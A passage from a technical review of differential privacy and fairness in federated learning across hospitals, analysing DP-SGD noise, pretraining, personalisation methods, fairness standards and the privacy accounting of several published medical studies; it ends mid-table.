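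The chest X-ray result in the table comes from Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*. They trained on 153,502 of their 193,311 X-rays, all in one place. They report that their private model reached 97% of the noise-free model's AUROC. Since guessing scores 0.5, it makes more sense to compare how far each model scores above 0.5. The private model kept 94% of the noise-free model's margin above 0.5 at an ε of 7.9, and 86% at an ε of 0.5.

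Their guarantee covers single images, but the 45,016 patients had more than four images each on average. For a patient with four, an ε of 7.9 per image adds up to about 32, which formally guarantees almost nothing. An ε of 0.5 per image adds up to 2, which limits membership inference. A hospital that wants to protect all of a patient's images together should therefore expect an accuracy loss closer to the one in the last column. The researchers also chose their training settings by accuracy on validation images, and the stated ε doesn't account for that choice.

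Differential privacy may reduce accuracy less at hospitals that took no part in the training. In another chest X-ray study in the review, AUROCs at outside institutions ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 without noise and from 0.67 to 0.89 with an ε of either 1 or 10. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that the noise may keep a model from fitting its training data too closely.

### Why the cost varies so much

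In DP-SGD, a hospital with $n$ patients adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma C/(qn)$ to each parameter's average gradient, where $qn$ is the batch size. If the model has $d$ parameters, the noise as a whole has a length of about $\sigma C\sqrt{d}/(qn)$. Clipping keeps the average gradient no longer than $C$, so

$$\frac{\text{length of noise}}{\text{length of gradient}} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\sigma\sqrt{d}}{qn}.$$

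The network in the chest X-ray study had 4.9 million parameters and was trained on batches of 128 images on average. With $\sigma = 1$, the noise in each step would be at least 17 times as long as the gradient. Training can still work, because the gradients of successive steps tend to point the same way, while the noise points in a random direction each time. Noise also does little harm in parameters that hardly affect the predictions, so the damage is smaller than the ratio suggests.

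The formula shows why large cohorts lose less accuracy. If hospitals A and C each put a tenth of their patients in a batch, a step with the same $\sigma$ uses the same amount of the privacy budget at both. But A's batches hold 1,000 patients and C's hold 10, so A's noise is a hundred times smaller.

It also shows why model size matters. The last layer of the X-ray network turns 512 features into eight diagnoses and has only about 4,100 parameters. If the researchers had trained only that layer, the ratio would have been 0.5 instead of 17. Most studies in the review used compact networks, and none used DP-SGD with vision transformers, a large type of image model that the noise appears to harm more. Most of the studies also avoided data augmentation (training on rotated or flipped copies of images), which Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found harmful with DP-SGD.

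But cohort size and architecture don't fully explain how much accuracy a model loses. The CT scans in the table came from only 1,625 patients, with 975 scans for training, yet the model lost almost no accuracy at an ε of 8. The task was to recognise pancreatic cancer, which a model trained without noise did nearly perfectly. Such a strong signal can probably survive noise that would hide a weaker one. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the larger losses on skin images and speech to small datasets, varied inputs and harder tasks.

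The CT model's privacy budget may also be larger than stated. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues give a sampling rate of 0.31, which is 512 divided by all 1,625 scans, but the model trained on only 975. If each batch held 512 scans, the rate was 0.53 and the true ε was higher than 8.

### Starting from public data

Pretraining a network on public data is the most consistent remedy in the review. A network that starts from random parameters has to learn to recognise edges, textures and organs before it can diagnose anything, and with DP-SGD it has to learn them from noisy gradients. A pretrained network learns these features from public images, without noise and without using any of the hospital's privacy budget. It then has less to learn during private training, which can take fewer steps or change fewer parameters.

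Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues pretrained their X-ray network on 210,652 images from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection. According to the review, networks they trained from scratch with differential privacy failed to learn meaningful features.

The choice of public data also matters. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) compares several starting points for one network, which the researchers then trained on medical images with DP-SGD. Two came from everyday photographs, one with human labels and one without, and another came from labelled chest X-rays. The kind of image mattered more than the way the network had learned from it. The researchers couldn't test a network that had learned from unlabelled chest X-rays, because nobody had released one with the same architecture.

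Chest X-rays are an unusually favourable case because large public collections of them exist. Hospitals studying a rare disease may find no public images of it. For tabular data, MIMIC-IV is public, but a model pretrained on one American hospital's codes may be of little use to hospitals that record different things. Less closely related data can still help. Pretraining on everyday photographs improved private models of brain MRI, and pretraining on ordinary speech improved private models of disordered speech. The speech model in the table still lost 11 points at an ε of 0.9.

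Using public data can also put patients' privacy at risk. MIMIC-CXR contains real patients' X-rays, and a hospital's ε doesn't limit what the finished model reveals about them. The 2026 comparison includes a network pretrained on MIMIC-CXR with differential privacy, which would protect those patients too.

### Noise from different hospitals partly cancels

Federations can also reduce the loss of accuracy by averaging across hospitals. When each hospital adds its own noise, one hospital's noise may push a parameter up while another's pushes it down, so part of the noise cancels out in the average.

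Suppose $K$ hospitals of equal size each send an update with independent noise $z_k$ of variance $s^2$. The noise in the average then has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k\right) = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{Var}(z_k) = \frac{1}{K^2}\cdot K s^2 = \frac{s^2}{K}.$$

With ten hospitals, the variance of the noise falls to a tenth of a single hospital's, and the standard deviation to about 32%. This doesn't weaken anyone's privacy, because each update was already private when it left the hospital. Pooled training would add noise only once for all the patients, which would reduce the standard deviation further, to a tenth of a single hospital's.

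When hospitals differ in size, the benefit is uneven. Take the disease rates that A, B and C published with an ε of 0.5, where the noise was $9.7/n_k$ at a hospital with $n_k$ patients. If the server weights each hospital by its share of the patients, $n_k/n$, every hospital contributes noise of $9.7/n$ to the average, whatever its size. The total is

$$\frac{9.7\sqrt{K}}{n} = \frac{9.7\sqrt{3}}{11{,}100} \approx 0.15 \text{ percentage points}.$$

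C's noise falls from 9.7 points to 0.15, but A's rises from 0.10 to 0.15. In general, training together reduces a hospital's noise only if it has less than $1/\sqrt{K}$ of the patients, where $K$ is the number of hospitals. With three hospitals the threshold is 58%, and A has 90%. The server could avoid the increase in A's noise by giving noisier hospitals less weight than their share of the patients.

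Averaging removes noise, but it doesn't remove real differences between hospitals. Liu and colleagues analyse the balance between the two in a simple model, in which each hospital estimates one number and the true values vary between hospitals with variance $\tau^2$. If $v$ is the variance of a hospital's own estimate, from both sampling error and privacy noise, the expected squared errors are

$$\text{alone: } v, \qquad\qquad \text{shared average: } \Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)\tau^2 + \frac{v}{K}.$$

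The shared average is better whenever $v$ is greater than $\tau^2$. Privacy noise increases $v$ but does not change $\tau^2$, so it can make sharing worthwhile for hospitals that would otherwise do better by themselves.

Suppose ten hospitals like B, with 1,000 patients each, want to know their own disease rates. The true rates vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The table shows the typical error in percentage points:

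| | Own estimate | Average of all ten | Best mix of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.95 | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| ε = 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.22 | 0.95 |

Without noise, a hospital's own estimate is more accurate than the average. Adding noise reverses this, because it raises the error of the hospital's own estimate by 43% and that of the average by only 3%. A mixture of the two is more accurate than either, and the best mixture with noise is as accurate as the hospital's own estimate without it.

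### A dial between local and shared training

To get such a mixture for a whole model, Liu and colleagues recommend mean-regularised personalisation. Each hospital $k$ trains its own model $w_k$ to minimise

$$F_k(w_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w_k - \bar w\rVert^2 ,$$

where $F_k$ is the error on its own patients and $\bar w$ is the average of all the hospitals' models. The penalty has the same form as in the first version of FedMAP.

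The number $\lambda$ works like a dial. At zero, each hospital trains alone, and larger values pull the models closer together. In the disease-rate example, a hospital's estimate becomes its own rate plus $\lambda$ times the average, divided by $1+\lambda$. The best setting is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{v}{\tau^2},$$

which is 0.6 without noise and 1.3 with it. Hospitals should therefore rely on each other more when they have stricter privacy budgets, and less when their patients differ more.

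The penalty itself uses none of the privacy budget, because a hospital can compute it from the models without looking at any records. Some other kinds of personalisation need extra access to the records. Ditto, for example, trains a separate personal model with extra passes through them. Methods that sort hospitals into groups have to test several models on each hospital's data, sometimes in every round. These methods have to add more noise to stay within the same budget.

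Liu and colleagues tested the approach on four non-medical datasets: readings from road sensors that identify passing vehicles, pupils' exam results, movements of people wearing Google Glass, and everyday photographs that they divided into artificial silos. On the vehicle data, local training beat federated averaging when no noise was added but lost to it when noise was added, as the simple model predicts. Mean-regularised personalisation generally did at least as well as both methods, and better than the other kinds of personalisation. Its advantage over local training and federated averaging was clearest at an ε of about 0.5 for the vehicles, 6 for the exam results and 1.5 for the Google Glass data.

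With very strict privacy budgets, federated averaging sometimes did better. Hospitals need a very large $\lambda$ at those budgets, and the penalty can outweigh the rest of the training objective. The right budget for each method will differ on medical data, but noise cancels the same way whatever the records contain.

### Fine-tuning and the price of choosing λ

A more familiar way to personalise a model is to train it together and then let each hospital fine-tune it on its own patients. With differential privacy, this can lose much of the benefit of sharing. The shared model has relatively little noise because the hospitals averaged their updates. When a hospital continues alone, every step adds fresh noise that is no longer averaged with that of other hospitals. On the vehicle data, fine-tuning didn't bring the improvement one would expect without privacy. Mean-regularised personalisation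 avoids this problem because it keeps pulling each hospital's model towards the average until training ends.

A hospital that keeps its final model to itself could also avoid this loss of accuracy by fine-tuning the model without noise, and its partners would still have seen only noisy updates.

Choosing $\lambda$ uses up privacy budget, as does tuning any other setting. Liu and colleagues did not count this in their main comparison, but later estimated its effect in the simple model. Even when the number of trials was random, with an average of ten, the extra noise sometimes cancelled the whole advantage over local training or federated averaging.

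A hospital might do better to guess $\lambda$. In the disease-rate example, any $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 3 gives a typical error of at most 1.03 points, compared with 0.95 for the best value and 1.22 for the plain average. It is less certain that a rough guess works as well for a neural network, but hospitals often know roughly how much their patients differ, and can use that to choose $\lambda$ without accessing the records again.

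### Papers that report almost free privacy

Several papers from 2026 report that hospitals can use differential privacy while losing little accuracy. These results depend heavily on what the stated ε covers and which model is the baseline.

Tertulino and Alencar (2026), in *A robust framework for secure cardiovascular risk prediction*, trained a model across five simulated hospitals with DP-SGD. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of high-risk patients that the model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. The score was 0.84 without noise, 0.78 at an ε of 13.4 and 0.65 at an ε of 6.6. The total loss of 0.19 is large for a privacy budget that still allows reliable membership attacks, though the paper describes it as graceful degradation.

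The task was also easier than a real one. The 30,000 patients were artificial, and fixed rules based on measurements such as blood pressure and cholesterol determined who was at high risk, whereas real diagnoses follow such rules much less closely.

The stated budget is too low for the smaller hospitals. Tertulino and Alencar calculated it for a hospital with the average number of patients, 6,000, but the smallest had 1,270. At the smallest, a batch of 32 is almost five times as likely to contain a given patient. Even allowing for the smaller number of steps, its true ε was probably around 30 when the stated ε was 13.4. They also standardised the measurements using all the patients' data together before dividing them up, which the budget doesn't cover.

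They credit much of their method's performance to the server's smoothing of updates over time. In each round, the server combines 90% of its previous running average with 10% of the new update. This makes any single step less noisy, but it doesn't cancel the noise as averaging between hospitals does, because each round's noise carries over into later steps. Its weight is 0.1 in the first step, 0.09 in the second and 0.081 in the third, and these weights eventually add up to 1. The method beat federated averaging, which scored 0.72 at the same budget, but the server also adjusts the size of its steps, which may account for some of the difference.

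A follow-up, *Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy* (Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida, 2026), used data from 5,158 real patients in five heart disease datasets. The F1 score was 79.5% without noise, 79.2% at a stated ε of 4.2 and 78.1% at a stated ε of 1.2. The noise here is meant to hide whether a whole hospital took part, so such a small loss is surprising with only five hospitals.

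The stated budgets don't fit the amount of noise. If every hospital adds noise with multiplier $\sigma$ to its whole update in each of $T$ rounds, Rényi accounting gives

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{T}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}.$$

The researchers used 100 rounds and a $\sigma$ of 0.8 for the result at $\varepsilon = 4.2$. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 138 for those settings, and 6.8 for even a single round. For the result at $\varepsilon = 1.2$, where $\sigma$ was 1.5, it gives about 54. Choosing a few hospitals at random for each round would lower these figures, but the paper doesn't describe doing this.

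Some of the accuracy figures can't be right either. In the Swiss dataset, 94% of the patients had heart disease, and the model reportedly found 77.4% of them. It must have been wrong about at least 21% of the Swiss patients, yet its reported accuracy is 90.2%. The figures for Cleveland and Long Beach have the same problem. This study is therefore weak evidence that differential privacy reduces accuracy only slightly.

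Das, Banerjee and Mohanty (2026), in *iGRAIL*, tested four noise levels on four datasets. On the cancer data, the AUROC fell only from 0.995 to 0.992 as ε fell from 125 to 34. But their comparison of budgets includes no model trained without noise, so it shows how accuracy changes as noise increases, but not how much accuracy is lost by adding privacy in the first place. Even an ε of 34 places no meaningful limit on membership inference.

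On the heart disease data, with the same privacy budgets, accuracy fell from 79% to 66% while the AUROC stayed at about 0.88. This can happen if the noise shifts everyone's predicted risk up or down together, which keeps the ranking intact but puts more patients on the wrong side of the cut-off. A hospital could probably recover some of the lost accuracy by moving the cut-off, but it would need patient records to choose the new one, and that uses more of the privacy budget.

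The two diabetes datasets were much larger and provide better evidence. The noise multiplier that gave an ε of 34 on the smaller datasets gave an ε of only 3.6 on these. As ε fell from 29 to 3.6, accuracy fell by about 0.1 points on one dataset and 0.2 on the other, while the AUROC rose slightly on both. Each ε covers a single training run and doesn't account for any choice among the four noise levels. Even so, a small loss of accuracy at this privacy budget is plausible when there are many patients.

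## What it means to treat hospitals fairly

A shared model can be accurate on average and still be a bad deal for one of the hospitals that trained it. Researchers have proposed several fairness standards to rule this out, but a model that meets one can badly fail another.

### Five standards and three models

Let $a_k$ be the shared model's accuracy at hospital $k$, meaning the share of patients it classifies correctly, and let $b_k$ be the accuracy of that hospital's local-only model. The main standards are:

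- Equal performance: $a_k$ is the same, or nearly the same, at every hospital.
- Best result for the worst-off hospital: the lowest $a_k$ is as high as possible.
- No hospital worse off than alone: $a_k \ge b_k$ everywhere.
- Equal gain: $a_k - b_k$ is the same at every hospital. Researchers who measure the gain by the model's error (its "loss") call this loss-gap parity.
- Reward in proportion to contribution: each hospital gets back, in accuracy or money, an amount that matches what its data added.

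Suppose hospitals A, B and C, with 10,000, 1,000 and 100 patients, can choose between three shared models:

| | A | B | C | Average over hospitals | Average over patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.783 | 0.889 |
| Model X | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.850 | 0.904 |
| Model Y | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.837 | 0.849 |
| Model Z | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.820 | 0.911 |

Model Y has the smallest spread between hospitals and the best result for the worst-off hospital, but hospital A would do better training alone. X and Z both leave every hospital better off than it would be alone. X has the best average over hospitals. Z has the most equal gains, at 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05. It also has the best average over patients, because nine in ten patients are at A. Federated averaging is meant to optimise the average over patients, so it would lead to Z, the model that is worst for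 C.

None of the three rewards hospitals in any obvious way for contributing more data, since C contributes the least and always gains the most accuracy. But under Z, A correctly diagnoses 200 more patients, B 40 more and C five more.

### Equal performance and the worst-off hospital

The case for equal performance is that a patient's chance of a correct diagnosis shouldn't depend on which hospital she attends. But a model that is equally bad everywhere also meets this standard. *FAIRVAR* (Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt, 2025) therefore defines the fairest model as the one whose performance varies least across hospitals, among models whose average error is within a set tolerance of the best possible.

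Helping the worst-off hospital leads to min-max training, which looks for

$$\min_w\; \max_k\; F_k(w),$$

where $F_k(w)$ is the model's average error at hospital $k$. Mohri and colleagues introduced this to federated learning in 2019. During training, the server keeps moving weight towards the hospitals with the highest errors.

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, offer a compromise called q-fair training, which they adapted from methods for sharing capacity in wireless networks:

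$$\min_w\; \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\,F_k(w)^{q+1}.$$

Here $p_k$ is usually the hospital's share of the patients. The gradient of this sum is $\sum_k p_k F_k^q\,\nabla F_k$, so each hospital's usual weight is multiplied by $F_k^q$. Setting $q = 0$ gives the ordinary average, and a very large $q$ gives min-max training. If C's error is three times A's, then $q = 1$ cuts A's weight from 100 times C's to about 33 times, and the two hospitals count equally when $q$ is about 4.2. Li and colleagues report that their method reduced the variance in accuracy between participants by 45% on average, with no loss in average accuracy.

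They don't aim for identical accuracy, because some participants' data are harder to predict than others'. In the example of hospitals D and E, which share a model with a single parameter $w$, D's error is $\tfrac12 w^2$, as before. Suppose that E's records now contain so many wrong labels that no model can get E's error below 0.5, and that E's error is $F_E = 0.5 + \tfrac92(w-1)^2$.

| Training aim | $w$ | D's error | E's error |
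|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 0.90 | 0.405 | 0.545 |
| q-fair, $q=1$ | 0.92 | 0.422 | 0.530 |
| Min-max | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Loss-gap parity | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.781 |

Min-max training raises D's error by 0.095 to lower E's by 0.045, and it can't correct the labels that cause most of E's error. The errors are also equal at $w = 1.25$, where both are 0.78, but Kharaghani and colleagues' tolerance is meant to exclude such models. *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Erraji, Perrot and Bellet, 2026) proves in general that if every hospital has exactly the same error, that error can't be lower than the best that the hospital with the hardest data could achieve on its own.

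Patients whose outcomes are harder to predict have the same effect as bad labels. In Tertulino's mortality study, the shared model did worst on the Medicine ward, which also had the highest death rate of the four units he could evaluate, at 3.29%. If outcomes on that ward are harder to predict, giving it more weight wouldn't help much.

The worst-off standard can also favour a change that helps a few patients but leaves many more misdiagnosed. Moving from X to Y gives C four more correct diagnoses per 100 patients, but A loses 600 correct diagnoses and B loses 20. Someone who cares most about the worst-off may accept that. But if C's problem is an old scanner or careless labelling, new equipment or better labels would probably help its patients more than reweighting the training, and no patient at A would get a worse diagnosis as a result.

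### No hospital worse off than alone

Hospitals join voluntarily, so a federation that makes one hospital worse off may lose that hospital. Under Y, A would leave, and the federation would lose 90% of its patients' data. B and C, training on what remained, might not reach 0.84 and 0.82. Y may therefore not be achievable, even if it looks fair.

This standard is realistic in some settings, such as the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, where all but one of the blood donation centres gained. But it is a weak standard. C would have to accept a model with an accuracy of 0.66, and the standard gives no basis for choosing between X and Z. It works better as a minimum, with another standard used to choose among the models that meet it. Of these, X is the best for the worst-off hospital.

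Measuring a hospital's accuracy on its own patients may also leave out part of what it gains from joint training. Erraji and colleagues point out that hospitals may join to do better on cases they rarely see. A hospital might accept slightly lower accuracy on its usual patients in return for a model that recognises a disease it sees twice a year.

Any hospital can protect itself by keeping its local-only model and using that one if the shared model turns out worse. A method called Ditto builds a more flexible version of this into the training. The hospitals train a shared model $w$ by federated averaging, and each hospital also trains a personal model $v_k$ that minimises

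$$F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k - w\rVert^2 .$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the personal model is a local-only model, and with a very large $\lambda$ it is the shared one. Mean-regularised personalisation uses a similar penalty, but it pulls each hospital's model towards the average of the personal models. In Ditto, the personal models never leave the hospitals and have no effect on $w$.

For D and E, the shared value is 0.9. With $\lambda = 1$, D's personal value is 0.45 and its error falls from 0.405 to 0.10, while E's error falls from 0.545 to 0.50. Neither hospital loses anything to the other, because their conflict came from having to use the same model. If each hospital chooses its own $\lambda$ using patients it has set aside, and zero is an option, it should seldom end up much worse off than it would be training alone. But a hospital like C has few patients to set aside, so it could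 easily choose badly.

### Equal gains

Loss-gap parity tries to allow for differences in difficulty. Erraji and colleagues define a hospital's gap as $r_k(w) = F_k(w) - F_k^*$, where $F_k^*$ is the lowest error the hospital could reach with its own data. A negative gap on new patients means that the shared model beats the local one. Their method, EAGLE, looks for

$$\min_w\; \frac1K\sum_{k} F_k(w) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k\ne k'}\big(r_k(w)-r_{k'}(w)\big)^2 ,$$

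which adds a penalty for differences between the gaps. For D and E, a large $\lambda$ gives $w = 0.75$, where both gaps are 0.281. Min-max training moves $w$ towards E, the hospital with the bad labels, and loss-gap parity moves it towards D.

Requiring equal gains is attractive because it protects hospitals with clean data from the effects of a partner's noisy data. But hospitals also differ in how much they can improve. A's accuracy is already 0.90 and can't rise much, so equal gains require holding C back. Choosing Z over X is hard to defend to C's patients, because it raises A's accuracy by one point and lowers C's by eight.

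EAGLE can even push a hospital's error up on purpose. In each round it multiplies hospital $k$'s gradient by

$$1 + \frac{4\lambda}{K-1}\sum_{k'\ne k}(r_k - r_{k'}).$$

If two hospitals have gaps of 0.1 and 0.5 and $\lambda = 1$, the multiplier for the hospital with the smaller gap is −0.6, so training makes the model worse for that hospital.

Erraji and colleagues saw this levelling down when they divided clear and ambiguous handwritten digits between five participants. With federated averaging, every participant did better than it would have alone, and average accuracy was 0.889. A small penalty ($\lambda = 0.3$) raised average accuracy slightly, to 0.897, and helped the participant that had gained least. With $\lambda = 3$, the gaps were nearly equal, but every participant did worse than it would have alone, and average accuracy fell to 0.818. They didn't test the method on medical data.

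The method also depends on knowing $F_k^*$. Erraji and colleagues estimate it by training a local model and testing it on held-out data, which requires enough examples to train a good model. A hospital would also have a reason to falsely report a lower local error, because its gap would look larger and the server would give it more weight.

### Rewarding contribution

Collecting and labelling records costs money, but a hospital can contribute nothing and still receive the shared model, simply by sending back the model it was given unchanged. Standards based only on accuracy do not discourage this free-riding. *Fairness and Privacy in Federated Learning and Their Implications in Healthcare* (Annapareddy, Preston and Fox, 2023) uses the term contribution fairness for approaches that reward participants according to what they add.

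The best-known way to measure contribution is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Suppose the hospitals join one at a time. Each gets credit for the improvement when it joins, and its score is the average credit over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the performance of a model trained by the group $S$, hospital $k$'s score is

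$$\phi_k = \sum_{S\,\not\ni\, k}\frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\big].$$

Suppose the three hospitals test every possible combination on a common set of patients, and measure accuracy in percentage points above guessing:

| A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 34 | 32 | 24 | 36 |

A gets credit for 30 points if it joins first, 14 if it joins after B alone, 22 if it joins after C alone, and 12 if it joins after both. A comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so its average is (30 + 30 + 14 + 22 + 12 + 12) / 6 = 20. B's score is 11 and C's is 5, and the three scores add up to the full 36.

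A simpler method measures how much worse the model would be without each hospital, which gives scores of 12, 4 and 2. These scores add up to only 18, because hospitals with similar data can partly replace one another. A free-rider should score about zero by either method.

Computing the Shapley value requires training seven models for three hospitals, 1,023 for ten and more than 33 million for 25. Large federations therefore have to estimate it from a sample of the orders in which hospitals could join.

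The scores also depend heavily on the test patients. If the test set has the same mix as the federation, fewer than one in a hundred test patients come from C. A model that is 20 points more accurate on C's patients then scores only about 0.2 points higher overall, even if C supplies the only cases of some rare disease. Annapareddy and colleagues describe another method that scores participants by the test accuracy of their own models. A hospital with difficult patients could then get a low score even if it contributes a lot.

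Even with a perfect score for each hospital's contribution, the hospitals would still have to choose what form the reward takes. If those that contributed less get weaker versions of the model, C's patients get worse care because their hospital is small. Money or credit for future projects would still reward the work of collecting data, and every patient could have the best available model.

### What fairness costs in accuracy

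In *MedFL-Stress*, Naseer, Azhar and Butt (2026) found no trade-off between fairness and average accuracy. They divided brain scans from 314 patients almost equally between four simulated hospitals. They changed the contrast of the images at one hospital, changed the brightness at another, added noise and blur at a third, and left the images at the fourth unaltered. They measured each model's tumour outlines with the Dice score, which is 0 when the model's outline and the reference outline don't overlap and 1 when they match exactly.

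| Method | Average Dice | Worst hospital | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.659 | 0.622 | 0.055 |
| Federated averaging | 0.640 | 0.592 | 0.085 |
| q-fair, $q=1$ | 0.643 | 0.596 | 0.081 |

These figures come from one run. In five repeat runs with less data per round, q-fair training again scored slightly higher than federated averaging, both on average and at the worst hospital (0.508 against 0.502). But the difference at the worst hospital could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.436$), and the gap between the best and worst hospitals was wider with q-fair training (0.094 against 0.087). The study therefore doesn't establish that q-fair training helps the worst-off hospital. It also couldn't test the method where it might matter most, because no hospital was large enough to dominate the others.

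The pooled model still had a gap of 0.055, nearly two thirds of the gap under federated averaging. Most of the inequality therefore came from the images, and choosing different federated weights is unlikely to remove it.

*FL-MedSegBench* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 federated methods for outlining organs, vessels and tumours. It concludes that Ditto protects the worst-off participants but slightly lowers the average score. The table gives Dice scores as percentages for the eight tasks used to study fairness. The participants were hospitals, scanners or separate public datasets.

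| Task | Worst, federated averaging | Worst, Ditto | Average, federated averaging | Average, Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 76.4 | 77.8 | 84.1 | 82.2 |
| Polyps | 49.7 | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.4 |
| Tissue slides | 60.1 | 64.6 | 66.8 | 69.2 |
| Breast ultrasound | 71.9 | 71.6 | 80.6 | 79.2 |
| Heart | 79.0 | 74.8 | 82.4 | 78.8 |
| Brain tumours | 78.4 | 76.0 | 85.6 | 82.2 |
| Retinal vessels | 68.5 | 55.8 | 73.0 | 65.8 |
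| Pancreas | 34.0 | 14.6 | 61.0 | 45.9 |

Only the prostate results fit that conclusion. On polyps and tissue slides, Ditto improved both the worst result and the average, and on the other five tasks it lowered both.

Poor tuning may explain many of the failures. Zhu and colleagues used the same very weak penalty, 0.001, for every task, which did little to keep the personal models close to the shared one. On the pancreas scans, Ditto scored 17.8 and 14.6 at the two weakest hospitals, close to their local-only scores of 22.6 and 16.2 and far below their federated averaging scores of 54.7 and 34.0. A stronger penalty would probably have helped these two hospitals.

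Even on the prostate scans, which method is fairer depends on the standard used. The worst result among the participants was better with Ditto than with federated averaging, but Ditto left two of the six participants about two points worse off than if they had trained alone. Federated averaging left no participant worse off by more than 0.12 points.

The clearest reported trade-off between accuracy and fairness comes from a conference abstract by Zhou, who used eICU, a public database of intensive-care stays at American hospitals. FedProx had the highest AUROC, about 0.933, but its accuracy varied considerably between hospitals and depended on their size. Zhou's method groups similar hospitals and gives each hospital a model tied to both its group's model and the shared one. Its AUROC was lower, about 0.903, but its accuracy hardly depended on hospital size.

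This is weak evidence that fairness lowers AUROC by 0.03. The abstract doesn't name the prediction task or give any margins of error. It reports an AUROC of about 0.84 for the lowest tenth of hospitals under the new method but no matching figure for FedProx, so the weaker hospitals may not have gained. The "variance" of 0.062 reported for FedProx is probably a standard deviation, since a true variance that large with an average near 0.933 would mean almost every hospital scored either 0 or 1.

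Other results from eICU also suggest caution. *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida, 2026) used seven federated methods to predict deaths at 49 eICU hospitals, tuning each method separately and running it ten times. The best and worst methods differed by only 0.009, and FedProx scored 0.815. Zhou may have predicted something easier, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But Zhou's difference of 0.03 between two methods is large compared with 0.009, and some of it could come from how Zhou tuned and tested them.

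### How noisy a worst-hospital score is

The worst score in a federation often comes from a small hospital with few patients to test on. Tertulino and colleagues included only hospitals with at least 100 deaths, yet the smallest had only about 25 deaths in its test data. At an AUROC near 0.82, so few deaths make its score uncertain by roughly 0.10 either way.

Picking out the lowest score makes this worse, because it tends to select hospitals that were unlucky. Suppose all 49 hospitals had a true AUROC of 0.82 and 25 test deaths each. Chance alone would put the lowest score at about 0.70, so a model that works equally well everywhere would appear to work badly at one hospital or more. Federations with more hospitals will tend to look less fair for the same reason.

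Small hospitals' gains are just as uncertain. Asad and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points at the smallest of their simulated hospitals, which had 98 patients. If a fifth of them were used for testing, the gain amounts to fewer than two extra correct predictions. If C tested on 20 patients, it couldn't reliably tell model Z (accuracy 0.70) from model Y (0.82).

The worst-off hospital can also change from one method to another. On the prostate scans, the participant that scored lowest under Ditto had scored slightly higher under federated averaging, where a different participant was last. The worst score was 1.5 points higher under Ditto, but both participants' scores varied by more than two points between runs. Comparing the two models on the same patients at each hospital is more informative, because an unusually hard set of test patients then affects both models.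 Repeating the training helps only with the randomness of training, and if the test patients stay the same, the results still depend on only 25 deaths.

### Fair to hospitals, unfair to patients

Patient-group fairness means comparable errors for groups such as men and women or old and young, and it is separate from fairness between hospitals. Suppose 80% of patients at every hospital belong to one group and 20% to another, and a model is right for 90% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller. Its accuracy is then 84% at every hospital, but patients in the smaller group are four times as likely to get a wrong answer.

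Hospital-level training can't detect this. If $\pi_{kg}$ is the share of hospital $k$'s patients in group $g$, and $F_{kg}$ is the model's error for them, then

$$F_k = \sum_g \pi_{kg}\,F_{kg}.$$

Min-max training, q-fair training and loss-gap parity all evaluate a model using only the totals $F_k$. A model that is right for 84% of both groups has the same totals as the one above, so each method would score the two models equally.

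If half the patients at another hospital belonged to the smaller group, the same model would have an accuracy of 0.75 there. The model would seem to treat the hospitals unequally, even though it treats each group the same way at both. Giving that hospital more weight might help the smaller group, but it might only improve results for the hospital's other patients. Annapareddy and colleagues warn that applying fairness methods to individual participants can make the shared model unfair, because the mix of protected groups differs between participants.

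The federation could instead treat each group at each hospital as a separate participant and apply min-max training to the errors $F_{kg}$. Annapareddy and colleagues also describe a method that sets an upper limit on each group's average error. A limit avoids some of the levelling down that comes from demanding equality, since a group whose error is already below the limit doesn't have to get worse. Both approaches need group-level results, which are even noisier than hospital-level ones. If a fifth of C's 100 patients belong to the smaller group and one in ten of that group has the disease, C has two cases for judging how well the model detects the disease in that group.

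## Whether privacy noise falls harder on small hospitals and under-represented patients

Differential privacy gives every record the same guarantee, but it can reduce a model's accuracy much more for some patients than for others. As the published disease rates showed, a small hospital needs more noise than a large one for the same ε. Even at a large hospital, accuracy can fall more for patients with rare conditions, because DP-SGD has the greatest weakening effect on what the model learns from their records.

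### How clipping and noise combine against rare cases

A model usually makes its largest errors on patients who differ from most of its training data, and large errors produce large gradients. Clipping shrinks the largest gradients most, so it reduces these patients' contributions to training the most. The noise then hides much of what remains, because each batch contains only a few such patients.

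For example, a batch of 100 patients might include two with a rare disease. The model already does fairly well on the other 98, whose gradients each have a length of 0.5 and all point the same way. The two patients with the rare disease have gradients of length 10, which point at right angles to the rest because learning about the disease means changing different parameters. The table shows the sum of the gradients in each direction and the noise when the noise multiplier σ is 1.

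| | Common direction | Rare direction | Noise in each direction |
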